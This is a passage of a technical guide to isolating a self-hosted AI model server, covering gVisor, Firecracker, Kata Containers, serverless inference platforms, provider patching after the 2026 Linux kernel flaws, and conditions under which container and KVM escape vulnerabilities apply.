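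A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and use little memory. The server's `read` call goes to the Linux kernel inside the microVM, called the guest kernel. If the guest kernel already has the data in its page cache, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs from a virtual disk. The processor then leaves the virtual machine, an event called a VM exit, and the hypervisor takes over.

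On Linux, a hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, inside the host kernel, manages the processor and memory. A virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary program, imitates devices such as the disk and network card. When the guest reads from its disk, the monitor reads the requested blocks from a file on the host and returns them. The host kernel handles the disk and network traffic, along with VM exits, but never receives the model server's system calls.

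| Server's action | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for its process number | Host kernel answers | Sentry answers | Guest kernel answers |
| Read a file from disk | Host kernel finds and reads the file | Sentry makes its own host call | Guest kernel asks the virtual disk for blocks |
| Send data over the network | Host kernel builds and sends packets | Sentry builds packets, host forwards them | Guest kernel builds packets, host forwards them |
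| Open the type of socket used in Copy Fail | Host kernel opens it unless a filter blocks it | Sentry doesn't offer it | Guest kernel may open it |

The last row shows how a separate kernel would have changed the Copy Fail attack. In a microVM, an attacker could still have become root, but only in the guest. The altered page cache would also have belonged to the guest, so the node's privileged pods would not have read from it. In gVisor, the attack would have failed at the first step, which fits Google's statement that the flaw didn't affect GKE Sandbox, which is built on gVisor.

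### What gVisor still trusts

Someone attacking the host from inside gVisor normally has to defeat the Sentry first. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors behind flaws in kernels written in C. gVisor's *Security Model* lists what the Sentry may do on the host: use files that are already open, exchange packets with a virtual network card, and make a small set of calls for jobs such as timers and synchronisation. It may not open files or create sockets itself, except in directfs and host networking modes.

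An attacker who takes over the Sentry is still confined by Linux namespaces and a seccomp filter that permits few system calls, and has few capabilities. To get further, they need a flaw in the host kernel that they can reach through those calls. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in both. The operator also has to trust the Gofer, which has somewhat more access to the host than the Sentry. They have to trust the container runtime too, because a flaw in containerd that started the container without gVisor would bypass all these protections.

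gVisor is less compatible with existing software than the Linux kernel, because a program can't use a kernel feature until gVisor's developers have written their own version of it. They deliberately leave out many specialised filesystems, devices and `ioctl` requests. GPU drivers depend on `ioctl` requests, so gVisor has a separate component that forwards selected ones to the host's driver. The company should therefore test each new release of its model server under gVisor before deploying it.

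### Firecracker's devices and jailer

A microVM avoids most of these compatibility problems because the guest runs a real Linux kernel. A program can use any feature of that kernel without exposing more of the host. The risk moves to the hypervisor, which can be very large. QEMU, a virtual machine monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code when Agache and colleagues examined it and could need up to 270 different system calls.

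AWS built Firecracker as a much smaller replacement for QEMU. In 2020 it had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Both use KVM, which added about 120,000 lines in the host kernel, so replacing QEMU with Firecracker cut the combined code from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000. These totals exclude other parts of the host kernel that these components call.

Firecracker is small mainly because it imitates so few devices. QEMU supports more than 40, including USB, video and audio devices. Firecracker's FAQ lists six:

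- a network card
- a disk
- a socket for communicating with programs on the host
- a "balloon" that lets the host take back memory from the guest
- a serial console
- a keyboard controller, used only to stop the virtual machine

Each device is host code that processes input from the guest, so leaving one out removes a possible route of attack. The virtual disk handles only numbered blocks and leaves files to the guest kernel, which keeps the host's large and complex filesystem code away from the guest.

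Firecracker has since added more virtual devices. Version 1.14.0 introduced a persistent memory device and another for adding memory to a running virtual machine. Version 1.13.0 introduced optional support for PCI, the standard way of connecting devices inside a computer, but according to the release notes, this is a different way to connect the existing virtual devices.

A companion program called the jailer confines Firecracker before the guest starts. It gives the Firecracker process its own process list, its own network namespace, and a directory containing little besides its program file and the files for that one virtual machine. It also removes the process's privileges. In the 2020 version, a seccomp filter allowed only 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 kinds of `ioctl` request. An attacker who broke out of the guest into Firecracker would therefore still be inside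 something like a very strict container. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence and announces a fix for a flaw in it.

Firecracker omits features that its intended users rarely need. It can't run Windows without major changes, and at its launch in 2018, AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* ruled out accelerators and direct access to physical devices. These device limits make it unsuitable for the example's model server, which needs a GPU, but not for the gateway.

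Firecracker could also suit a model small enough to run without a GPU. It can limit a guest's outgoing bandwidth separately from its incoming bandwidth, and it enforces the limit from outside the guest, so an intruder who became root in the guest could not remove a cap meant to slow the theft of weights.

Neither gVisor nor Firecracker alone can prevent side-channel attacks on the processor, in which one program infers another's data from effects such as timing. On hosts that run many customers' code, AWS turns off the feature that lets two programs run on the same processor core at once. It also avoids sharing memory pages and files between virtual machines.

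### How Kata Containers runs a pod

Firecracker runs virtual machines, but it doesn't manage pods or container images. Kata Containers, an open-source project, connects virtual machines to Kubernetes. When the kubelet calls containerd or CRI-O to create a pod, Kata's runtime starts a virtual machine for it. An agent inside the virtual machine starts the pod's containers, using Linux namespaces and cgroups in the guest kernel. Red Hat uses this design for sandboxed containers on OpenShift, with QEMU as the virtual machine monitor.

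All the containers in a pod share one guest kernel. In the example, the model server shares a pod with the proxy that checks callers' certificates. An intruder in the server could use a flaw in the guest kernel to take over the proxy and steal its certificate, so the settings in the hardened manifest still matter. The job that downloads the weights runs in a separate pod and would get its own virtual machine.

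The operator can choose the virtual machine monitor. The Kata Containers documentation describes four: QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball. It recommends Dragonball for most users. Firecracker is the only one of the four that can't share files with the host or give a pod direct access to a physical device such as a GPU. The project's overview of version 4.0 doesn't list Firecracker among the monitors that the new Rust runtime supports.

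The choice of virtual machine monitor affects how much host code the operator has to trust. According to the Kata Containers threat model, part of QEMU's virtual network card runs in the host kernel by default for speed, so an attacker who exploited that part would already have kernel privileges. The other three monitors handle network traffic in user space.

Isolation also depends on how the weights volume is attached. If the guest receives it as shared files, a host program called virtiofsd opens them on the guest's behalf. This program starts as root and then confines itself to the shared directory. Attaching the volume as a virtual disk avoids it. An experimental option, which Kata leaves off by default, gives the guest direct access to the host's page cache. This would bring back some of the sharing that made Copy Fail dangerous to neighbouring containers.

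Most Linux programs should run unchanged under Kata, but system pods that need the node's own network or processes have to stay in ordinary containers. All four monitors need KVM. The example's node is probably a rented virtual machine, so the provider would have to allow nested virtualisation (running virtual machines inside virtual machines). If it doesn't, the company would have to rent a whole physical machine. gVisor's default mode doesn't need virtualisation support, so it is easier to adopt on rented nodes.

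### Selecting a runtime for the example

In Kubernetes, an object called a RuntimeClass selects the runtime for a pod. An administrator first installs Kata or gVisor on the nodes and gives the configuration a name, known as a handler. For Kata, the RuntimeClass and the change to the model server's pod could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata: {name: own-kernel}             # available to the whole cluster
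handler: kata                            # must match the name set on the node
scheduling:
  nodeSelector: {runtime: kata}          # only use nodes with Kata installed
---
# In the model server's pod, add one line:
spec:
  runtimeClassName: own-kernel
```

To use gVisor, the administrator would create a similar class with gVisor's handler, often called `runsc`. *Kata Containers Isolation*, from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running AI agents, uses the same field to select either runtime. The administrator can also specify in a RuntimeClass how much extra memory and processor time the sandbox needs, so that the scheduler leaves room for it.

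The company should check the rest of the manifest against the new runtime. It may have to remove `hostUsers: false`, because not every runtime supports Kubernetes user namespaces.

Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* explains that a pod fails if it names a class that doesn't exist or one whose handler the node can't run. But if the pod names no class, Kubernetes uses the default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers. An engineer who forgets to name the class would get a working model server and no warning that it shares the host's kernel. The platform team should therefore use an admission policy to require the class in the assistant's namespace. Only cluster administrators should be able to create or replace RuntimeClasses, since anyone else who could do so could point the same name at an ordinary runtime.

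### Failures that cross no kernel boundary

gVisor, Firecracker and Kata all help most against hostile code, whether it arrives in a model file, a library or a request. The code may take over the model server and even its kernel, but it needs a further flaw to control the node.

Separate kernels isolate tenants from each other only if each tenant has its own sandbox, so gVisor's developers advise running different customers' workloads in different sandboxes. Running a shared vLLM server on its own kernel does not stop the timing leak in the server's cache.

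gVisor, Firecracker and Kata also differ in how they protect against one tenant starving another of resources. gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to limit processor time and memory. Firecracker and Kata give each virtual machine a set number of virtual processors and amount of memory, and Firecracker can also limit disk and network use. None of them divides the model server's key-value cache fairly among its users.

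A separate kernel does not block connections that the network policy allows. If an intruder uploads the model's weights to a permitted cloud storage service, gVisor's Sentry or the virtual machine's guest kernel builds the packets and the host forwards them.

Separate kernels do not limit the damage from a stolen storage credential, which works from outside the sandbox. gVisor's developers warn, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture", and the same is true of a virtual machine.

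A separate kernel makes the network rules harder to remove, because an intruder who becomes root inside a microVM still isn't root on the node. gVisor's developers also say that its sandbox can't alter the host's network controls or cgroups.

### The reply from those who prefer containers

For one organisation running a trusted model server, a separate kernel may guard against the least likely failure. An attacker would have to reach the server, run code in it, and then exploit the host kernel from inside a hardened container. Once they can run code in the server, they can already read the weights and prompts. A separate kernel doesn't close easier ways in, such as an exposed port. It also adds software that the organisation has to test and patch, and GPU support is a likely source of trouble.

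The example company may already meet AWS's standard. If it rents its node as a virtual machine, the cloud provider's hypervisor separates it from other customers. If it also reserves that node for the model server, the server shares a kernel only with the company's own system pods. This resembles the first version of Lambda, which ran each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine.

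The claim that an escape is unlikely is the weak part of this reply. After Copy Fail, a company can't assume that an intruder in a container will have no kernel flaw to exploit, especially in the weeks before patches arrive. A safer argument is that an escape from the example's model server would gain the attacker little, but that holds only if the node runs nothing else of value and its system pods have few permissions in the rest of the cluster.

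It stops holding if the company lets its assistant write and run code. Kata co-founder Xu Wang says in a Superuser account that nobody can vouch for code written by a model, so it belongs in a stronger sandbox, like code from an unknown cloud customer. Another speaker in the same account says standard containers may be fine for agents that only summarise text or do calculations, but wants a stronger boundary for agents whose actions affect the real world.

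The company can use different runtimes for different pods. It could keep the model server in a hardened container on its own node and run the code the assistant generates under gVisor or Kata. The gateway is also a good candidate for gVisor or Kata, since it handles requests from every user, doesn't need a GPU and, in LiteLLM's case, has a record of serious flaws.

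## The case for serverless inference

A company can also get a separate kernel by giving its container to a provider that sandboxes every workload. Advocates of serverless inference argue that most teams are safer this way. To run the example's model server well itself, the company has to patch nodes within days, install a sandbox runtime, write admission policies and test its network rules. A small platform team will probably fall behind on some of this. A provider does the work once for all its customers and can replace a host without waiting for any of them. Customers also have fewer chances to make mistakes. Those who exposed GPU monitoring programs at Voltage Park could not have done so on hosts they didn't run.

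The provider takes responsibility for the host, but usually not for the contents of the container. If the company packages vLLM itself, it still has to fix any flaw in vLLM.

### Functions, containers and GPU platforms

Providers sell three different things as serverless. AWS Lambda runs functions and, according to AWS, gives each execution environment its own Firecracker microVM and kernel. But Lambda has no GPUs, according to Blaxel's *AWS Lambda GPU support in 2026*, and AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists maximums of 10,240 MB of memory per function and 10 GB per container image. The example's 16 GB of weights exceed both limits. A 4-bit copy of about 4 GB would fit but would have to run on the equivalent of about six virtual processors.

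Lambda is better suited to the assistant's tools. The company could put the customer lookup in one function and the email sender in another, each with its own permissions. For code that the assistant writes, AWS sells Lambda MicroVMs, which give each user or job a separate virtual machine for up to eight hours. Lambda Managed Instances runs functions on machines in the customer's own account, and AWS still patches those machines. AWS raised the memory limit for these functions to 32 GB in March (AWS, 2026), but customers can't choose machines with GPUs, according to *The biggest re:Invent 2025 serverless announcements* (2025).

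Container services run an ordinary container image, usually for longer than a function runs. On AWS Fargate, the unit is a task, which holds one or more containers. According to AWS re:Post, the company's community site, each task gets its own machine, which is never shared and is discarded when the task ends. AWS (2026) announced in June that a task could have 32 virtual processors and up to 244 GiB of memory, more than enough to hold the example model's weights. But AWS's *Amazon ECS task definition differences for Fargate* lists the GPU setting as invalid, so a task can't request a GPU.

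AWS's *When to use Amazon ECS Managed Instances* recommends Managed Instances instead of Fargate for GPU jobs. Managed Instances packs several tasks onto one machine, so a customer who leaves Fargate to get a GPU loses Fargate's strongest protection unless they give each application its own pool of machines.

Google Cloud Run does offer GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *GPU support for services*, each instance can use one GPU, either an L4 with 24 GB of memory or an RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB. The example's model fits on either. But vLLM uses up to 90% of GPU memory by default, so the L4 would have only 5.6 GB left after loading the weights, enough for a single request of 32,768 tokens. The RTX PRO 6000 would have 70.4 GB left, enough for about 15 such requests and some working memory.

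Cloud Run lets customers choose between two environments, one using gVisor and the other a microVM, as Google Cloud's *Select an execution environment for services* explains. Google Cloud adds a layer of hardware virtualisation to both because the underlying machines host instances from different customers.

| | Lambda functions | Fargate | Cloud Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | MicroVM per environment | Machine per task | gVisor or microVM per instance |
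| GPU | None | None | One L4 or RTX PRO 6000 |
| Memory limit | 10 GB | 244 GiB | 32 GiB, higher with the larger GPU |
| Image size | 10 GB | Must fit on the task's disk | No direct limit |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per call | None fixed | 60 minutes per request |
| Reuse between requests | Yes, one at a time by default | Yes | Yes, several at once by default |
| Other customers on the same machine | Yes | No | Yes |

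AWS raised Lambda's time limit for ordinary functions from 15 to 30 minutes in late 2026. Web Functions, a Lambda product for web servers, differ from the table in that each environment has only 2 GB of memory and handles up to 64 requests at once by default.

Serverless GPU platforms such as Modal specialise in AI work. Customers define their containers in code, and the platform finds GPUs to run them. Modal isolates each container in its own sandbox with technologies such as gVisor or microVMs. Modal also sells inference endpoints, so a customer has to check which product's storage and access rules apply.

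### One request through Cloud Run

Suppose the company moves its model server to Cloud Run with the larger GPU and keeps the gateway in its private network. When a user asks a question, the gateway attaches a Google-signed token that identifies its service account. Google's front end decrypts the connection, and Cloud Run checks that this account may invoke the service. A caller without permission never reaches vLLM, so a stranger can't exploit a flaw that requires no vLLM credentials.

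Cloud Run then passes the request to an instance with room for it. If none is running, a scheduler picks a host, which creates a sandbox and starts the container. Google Cloud lets the request wait up to ten seconds or 3.5 times the service's average start-up time, whichever is longer. If the server usually takes two minutes to start, a request can wait up to seven minutes.

Loading the weights takes some planning because memory and start-up time are both limited. Cloud Run holds its file system in memory, so a downloaded copy uses 16 GB of the instance's memory before the server copies it to the GPU. On an L4 instance with the minimum 16 GiB, that would leave about 1 GB for everything else. Google Cloud also limits an instance to 600 Mbit/s for traffic outside the customer's private network. At that rate, the download takes just over three and a half minutes. The usual start-up limit is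 four minutes, although Google's sample configuration for GPU services includes a check that allows 30.

The company could instead put the weights in the container image. Cloud Run fetches the image itself, so the model server's account needs no permission to read storage. The image's digest and an admission check on its signature then cover the weights as well as the software. But every update to vLLM produces another image containing 16 GB of weights.

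Once the server is ready, it receives the prompt, processes it alongside other requests and streams back the answer. The instance then stays available for the next caller. Cloud Run may shut down an idle instance at any time and won't keep it for more than 15 minutes, unless the company has set a minimum number of instances. It normally sends the server a signal first and gives it ten seconds to finish. The next instance starts from the original image.

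### What reuse leaves behind

Without reuse, the server would have to load 16 GB for every question. But reuse also lets one request leave data behind for the next. In the example, vLLM's cache still holds text from earlier prompts, so the timing leak between users is the same as on the company's own node.

Lambda normally gives an environment one request at a time, but the same process handles many in a row. Global variables, open connections and files in the temporary directory, `/tmp`, remain between requests. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, data can persist for hours. If the customer lookup function saves a record to `/tmp` and fails before deleting it, the next call can read that file, even when it is made for a different user.

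An intruder who gets code running through one request can exploit instance reuse by changing the program in memory and copying the prompts that arrive later. Cloud Run's writable file system makes this a little easier than the read-only one in the hardened manifest. The change disappears when the instance shuts down, but a busy instance may last for days.

Neither Lambda nor Cloud Run reuses an environment for another cloud customer, and Lambda doesn't reuse one for a different version of the same function. After a suspected intrusion, the company can therefore get clean Lambda environments by publishing a new version and moving all traffic to it, but this doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. AWS recommends separate functions to keep data from leaking between calls. If the company's own customers must not see each other's data, following that advice would mean one function per customer.

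Some platforms shorten start-up by saving the memory of a program that has finished loading and starting new instances from that copy. These memory snapshots can outlast any instance, and Modal keeps snapshots of functions and servers for 30 days. A snapshot contains any password loaded before it was taken. Every instance started from it begins with the same values, including keys meant to be random that the program generated while loading. The company should load secrets and generate keys after each instance starts from the snapshot. Modal tells customers not to use memory snapshots for protected health information.

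### Settings the provider leaves to the customer

Cloud Run applies much of the hardened manifest to every container. It has no privileged mode, blocks privilege escalation and filters system calls. The customer still controls what a model server can reach, and the default settings for that are looser.

Outbound internet access is the most important of these. By default, a Cloud Run service can connect to any address on the internet, and an intruder could copy out the weights in under four minutes at 600 Mbit/s. Connecting the service to a private network doesn't change this, because only traffic for private destinations goes through that network. The company has to route all traffic through its network and add a firewall rule that blocks what the server doesn't need. Google also lets an organisation's administrators enforce this routing for every service.

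Lambda functions can also reach the internet by default, but attaching one to a private network removes that access until the customer adds a route. Engineers who know only one of these platforms could easily misjudge the other. Modal lets customers control outbound traffic from its Sandboxes, and tells them to restrict it when they run code written by users or models.

A serverless workload also has an identity, called a role on AWS and a service account on Google Cloud. Cloud Run uses a default account unless the customer chooses another, and other workloads in the project may share that default. Google recommends a dedicated account for sensitive workloads. The example's server can use an account with no permissions because its image contains the weights.

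Serverless platforms also differ in how they control who may call a model. Cloud Run checks every caller's permission unless the customer selects public access, and a separate setting can limit callers to internal networks. A Lambda function accepts calls only from its owner and from accounts the owner has approved. Modal leaves authentication to the customer but can block unauthenticated endpoints across a workspace.

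Passwords and API keys belong in a secrets service, where the company can replace them without rebuilding the image. A secrets service doesn't protect a secret from an intruder who has broken into the program that uses it. Google also warns that the boundary between containers in one Cloud Run instance is weaker than the boundary around the instance. The company should therefore not put its gateway, which holds keys for other AI providers, in the same instance as the model server.

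Cloud Run can check the signatures on container images before running them, but Lambda's code signing works only for ZIP archives, whose contents can't exceed 250 MB. A company that packages a model as a container image for Lambda therefore has to check the signature in its release pipeline.

Finally, the customer needs to limit how many instances can run. A flood of requests slows the assistant down on the company's own node, but on a serverless platform it can start more instances and increase the bill. Google gives a new GPU project a quota of three GPUs, which acts as a crude spending cap. Three GPUs running all month use 2,160 GPU-hours, and a maximum of two instances reduces that to 1,440. Google Cloud's *About maximum instances* explains that quotas count everything a project runs in a region, so another team's experiment can use up the GPUs the assistant needs. Lambda's default cap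 is 1,000 simultaneous executions for each account and region, though new accounts start lower. Customers can also set a lower cap for each function.

For the example, the Cloud Run settings could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: serving.knative.dev/v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: assistant
  annotations:
    run.googleapis.com/ingress: internal            # no calls from the internet
spec:
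  template:
    metadata:
      annotations:
        autoscaling.knative.dev/maxScale: "2"       # at most two GPUs
        run.googleapis.com/cpu-throttling: "false"  # required with a GPU
        run.googleapis.com/gpu-zonal-redundancy-disabled: "true"
        run.googleapis.com/network-interfaces: '[{"network":"private","subnetwork":"models"}]'
        run.googleapis.com/vpc-access-egress: all-traffic
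    spec:
      serviceAccountName: model-server@example.iam.gserviceaccount.com
      containerConcurrency: 15                      # requests per instance
      containers:
      - image: europe-west4-docker.pkg.dev/example/models/assistant@sha256:<digest>
        ports: [{name: http1, containerPort: 8000}]
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "20", memory: 80Gi, nvidia.com/gpu: "1"}
        startupProbe:                               # allow 30 minutes to load
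          tcpSocket: {port: 8000}
          periodSeconds: 1
          timeoutSeconds: 1
          failureThreshold: 1800
      nodeSelector:
        run.googleapis.com/accelerator: nvidia-rtx-pro-6000
```

The firewall rule and the gateway's permission to call the service are separate objects. The file isn't longer than the hardened container's manifest, and the company doesn't need a RuntimeClass, a GPU driver or a node with it.

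### Who patched what in May 2026

The kernel flaws of spring 2026 tested the promise that the provider handles patching. AWS's May 13 bulletin gives dates for Copy Fail and the related DirtyFrag flaws, and shows that "managed" covers several arrangements.

| Service | Copy Fail fix | DirtyFrag fix | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fargate | By May 15 or 19, depending on version | By May 25 | None |
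| SageMaker training, processing and batch jobs | Jobs started after May 15 | Jobs started after May 20 | None |
| SageMaker inference endpoints | After May 15 | After May 20 | Restart or update, or wait for AWS |
| SageMaker notebooks | After May 15 | After May 20 | Restart, or wait for AWS |
| SageMaker HyperPod clusters | By May 15 | By May 20 | Update the cluster software |
| Kubernetes nodes on EKS | Available by May 13 | By May 19 | Install the new node image |

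SageMaker is AWS's platform for training and running models. Its jobs were the easiest to patch because each new job starts on a fresh machine. An inference endpoint may run for months, so its owner had to restart or update it to get the new kernel promptly. AWS said it would patch existing resources itself once fixes were available, except for HyperPod, a product for large training clusters.

Fargate customers didn't have to apply fixes themselves, but they had to wait for AWS to do it. Copy Fail became public on April 29, and the first Fargate fix was due 16 days later. AWS released patched images for self-managed Kubernetes nodes before then, and it scheduled the DirtyFrag fixes in the same order. In both cases, a diligent team running its own nodes could have patched them before Fargate was fixed.

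That weakens the claim that providers patch faster, but not the claim that most teams are better off. A fixed image only helps once it is installed, and many teams take longer than two weeks to do that. The delay was also less dangerous on Fargate, because an attacker who became root through Copy Fail would have found no other customer's task on the machine and none of the privileged system pods that run on an ordinary Kubernetes node.

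Modal instead publishes a general promise to fix critical flaws in its own systems within 24 hours of a fix becoming available, and high-severity flaws within a week. Copy Fail's score of 7.8 would normally make it high-severity. The promise is not evidence of what Modal did, but customers can hold the company to it.

None of these arrangements covers everything in the container. Modal makes the customer responsible for images, dependencies and code. Google can automatically update the base layer of some containers, mainly those it builds from the customer's source code, and can do so within hours in an emergency. A company that packages its own vLLM image should expect to rebuild it for every serious vLLM flaw.

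### Objections from those who run their own hosts

A customer can't inspect a serverless host. The example company can check the kernel version on its own node, search the node for signs of an intruder and keep a copy of its disk as evidence. On Cloud Run or Fargate, it has to rely on the provider's word and outside audits. For example, AWS's May bulletin doesn't mention Lambda, and a customer can't directly find out whether Lambda's hosts needed the patch or when they got it.

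AWS's Nitro Sandboxes partly address the weak isolation of containers by putting each container, pod or task in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine. They also support attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of what is running, so customers can check part of what they would otherwise have to take on trust.

Serverless inference also gives a third party the prompts and weights. Cloud Run decrypts each request before passing it to the container, so Google's systems handle the prompt in readable form. Modal may keep the inputs and outputs of ordinary functions for up to seven days, but it doesn't store those of its servers and inference endpoints. If a customer's code logs prompts, Modal keeps them for one day on its cheapest plan and 30 days on the next.

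Providers reply that their own staff can't access customer data. Rediff's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Unveils Vision For AI Agentic Era* (2026) reports Garman's claim that this applies even to Amazon employees and data on AWS servers. Such a restriction protects better against a dishonest employee than against a platform flaw or a court order. How much the objection matters depends on where the models would otherwise run. The example company already rents its node and stores its weights with Google, so moving to Cloud Run exposes little more. For an organisation that keeps its models on its own premises, the move would be a large concession.

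A shared failure is a more serious objection than third-party access, because one mistake by a provider can expose many customers at once, and none of them can patch it. Nanos and colleagues found that one GPU cloud provider's dashboard credential gave access to every customer's metrics. A company that misconfigures its own cluster usually harms only itself. The case for serverless therefore depends on the provider. Before choosing one, a company should find out how the provider isolates customers from one another, how quickly it promises to patch, and what an independent auditor has checked.

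A badly scoped role is as dangerous on a serverless platform as anywhere else. Suppose the company gives all the assistant's functions one role, which can read every customer record and send email, because a single role is easier to maintain. An intruder who gets code running in the email function can then read the whole customer database through AWS's ordinary interfaces. The Firecracker microVM around the function and AWS's patching would not prevent this, even if both worked as designed.

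## Do containers and virtual machines hold against attack?

Which boundary the example company needs depends partly on how often attackers can break each one. It is too simple to say, as many do, that containers aren't a security boundary at all or that a virtual machine settles the matter. Researchers found serious flaws in both containers and virtual machines in 2025 and 2026. Most of these flaws work only under certain conditions, so they matter here only if an intruder in the example's model server could have met those conditions.

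### Flaws in the software that starts containers

The three runc flaws of November 2025 each have a severity score of 7.3. They allow a complete breakout from a container, after which an attacker might take over the kubelet and every other pod on the node (CNCF, 2025). But the attacker must control how a container starts, through a malicious image or custom mount settings. runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three flaws. Running containers as an ordinary user or in a user namespace reduces the risk. SELinux and AppArmor give only partial protection because one of the flaws bypasses them.

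In June 2026, containerd had five flaws affecting versions 1.7 to 2.3. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) gives their scores and conditions. Some involve checkpoints (saved copies of running containers), and one involves CDI, a standard that GPU software often uses to give containers access to devices.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Conditions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50195 | Run code in another pod on the node | Untrusted image | 8.8 |
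| CVE-2026-53488 | Run commands on the host | Untrusted image | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-53492 | Give a container extra devices and host directories | Untrusted checkpoint, CDI enabled | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-53489 | Read any file on the host | Untrusted checkpoint, restoring enabled | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-47262 | Disrupt every container on the node | Untrusted image | 6.5 |

Patched versions of containerd fix all five. Until operators could install them, AWS mainly advised allowing only trusted images, a rule that the signature check in the example's namespace already enforces. Neither CNCF nor AWS mentions attacks that used any of these runc or containerd flaws.

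These flaws would have been of little use to someone who broke into the example's model server through a prompt. The server has no Kubernetes credential, so the intruder couldn't have started a container from their own image. The flaws matter much more to platforms where customers supply the images. Switching such a platform to Kata or gVisor might not have stopped CVE-2026-53488, because containerd runs on the host and reads the image's settings outside the sandbox.

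### Kernel flaws and the count of 5,976

An intruder already running code in the model server is more likely to attack the kernel. The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published between January and late September 2026, or more than 20 a day. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the company's conclusion that "containers are no longer a security boundary."

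That count is a poor guide to the security of a confined model server. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have given a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, even if no one has shown how to exploit the bug. Many of the bugs are in drivers for hardware the node doesn't have or in modules it never loads. Others can only crash the machine, or require a permission that a hardened container lacks.

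Even the year's best-known flaws had conditions like these. Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) has a severity score of 7.8 and lets an ordinary user alter cached files, much as Copy Fail did. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) notes that a working demonstration is public. But the demonstration needs a kernel module that Amazon Linux doesn't include, so AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) at first called Amazon Linux unaffected. In a follow-up bulletin, AWS listed Amazon Linux kernels as affected and released updates for them.

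Attackers can get around such conditions by combining flaws, as in DirtyFrag. One of its two flaws requires the attacker to create a namespace, which Ubuntu blocks with AppArmor. The other requires a module that most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) reports that the combined attack works on most distributions.

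Exploiting CVE-2026-72018, also rated 7.8, requires the capability to change network settings across the whole system (`CAP_NET_ADMIN`). The example's server has dropped every capability, so an intruder there couldn't have used the flaw. A networking pod on the same node might well hold that capability, which is another reason to limit the number of privileged pods. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw in July.

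CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in Unix sockets with a severity of 7.8, lets an attacker escape from a container and become root on the host. Programs use these sockets to communicate with others on the same machine. A model server with several processes probably needs them, so a filter that blocked them would break the server. A user namespace may not help either, because an attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory may be able to change the records that namespaces depend on. As of late September, CISA had not listed the flaw as exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026).

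### Kernel flaws that outsiders can reach

Attackers could exploit two flaws from autumn 2026 without being inside the container. CVE-2026-98432, in the kernel's code for accepting network connections, has a severity of 9.8. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a working demonstration that gains root on servers accepting multipath TCP, a variant of TCP that can use several network routes at once. Programs written in recent versions of the language Go accept multipath TCP by default where the kernel allows it. Much of Kubernetes is written in Go, so operators should check their nodes as well as their model servers. By early November, researchers had seen scanning for vulnerable machines but no mass exploitation.

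NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288) lets an outsider crash a server through any open TCP port. Its severity scores range from 5.9 to 7.5. IT-Administrator's *NoisyTCP* points out that a crash takes down the host and every container on it. In tests on virtual machines, the attack took five seconds to two minutes, but on a quiet physical server it took about 14 hours. The kernel's developers fixed it on November 3.

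A separate kernel gives substantial protection here. An attacker who reached a model server in a microVM would crash or take over only the guest, and gVisor has its own TCP code. The example's network policy would have kept strangers from connecting to the model server, but the gateway usually has to accept connections from a much wider group.

Attackers exploited the kernel flaw Copy Fail within days of its disclosure. Arghire (2026) reports in *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* that in September CISA added three more kernel flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A listing shows that attackers have used a flaw somewhere, but not whether they used it to escape a container.

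Dropping capabilities, filtering system calls and leaving out unused modules would have blocked several of these attacks, so it goes too far to say that containers are no boundary. But at times in 2026, operators could not rely on even a well-configured container, because an exploitable kernel flaw was public and many of them had no patch to install.

### Firecracker and KVM

The two Firecracker flaws of early 2026 were narrow. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4532 · Amazon · Firecracker* (2026) describes how someone with an account on the host could use CVE-2026-1386 to make the jailer overwrite the host's files, but only if they could already write to the jailer's directories. An intruder inside a guest can't use this flaw.

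CVE-2026-5747 crosses the boundary between guest and host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker needs root in the guest, and the operator must have turned on PCI support, which is off by default. Even then, the likely result is a crash. Running code on the host also requires something like a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. No AWS service was vulnerable.

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw in KVM, went unnoticed for 16 years before security researcher Hyunwoo Kim discovered it. To exploit it, an attacker needs root in a virtual machine and a host that offers nested virtualisation. For most virtual machines, the processor translates memory addresses and the faulty code never runs, but nested virtualisation makes KVM use that code. SC Media quotes a security director as saying that few people had reviewed it because the feature is optional.

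The public demonstration of Januscape only crashes the host. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim has a separate, unreleased exploit that takes full control, and that he submitted Januscape to kvmCTF, Google's bounty programme for KVM. In July, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known exploitation. Red Hat advises operators who can't patch to disable nested virtualisation. Kim's *Zapscape* (2026) lists two more KVM escapes from the same year, ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) and Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561).

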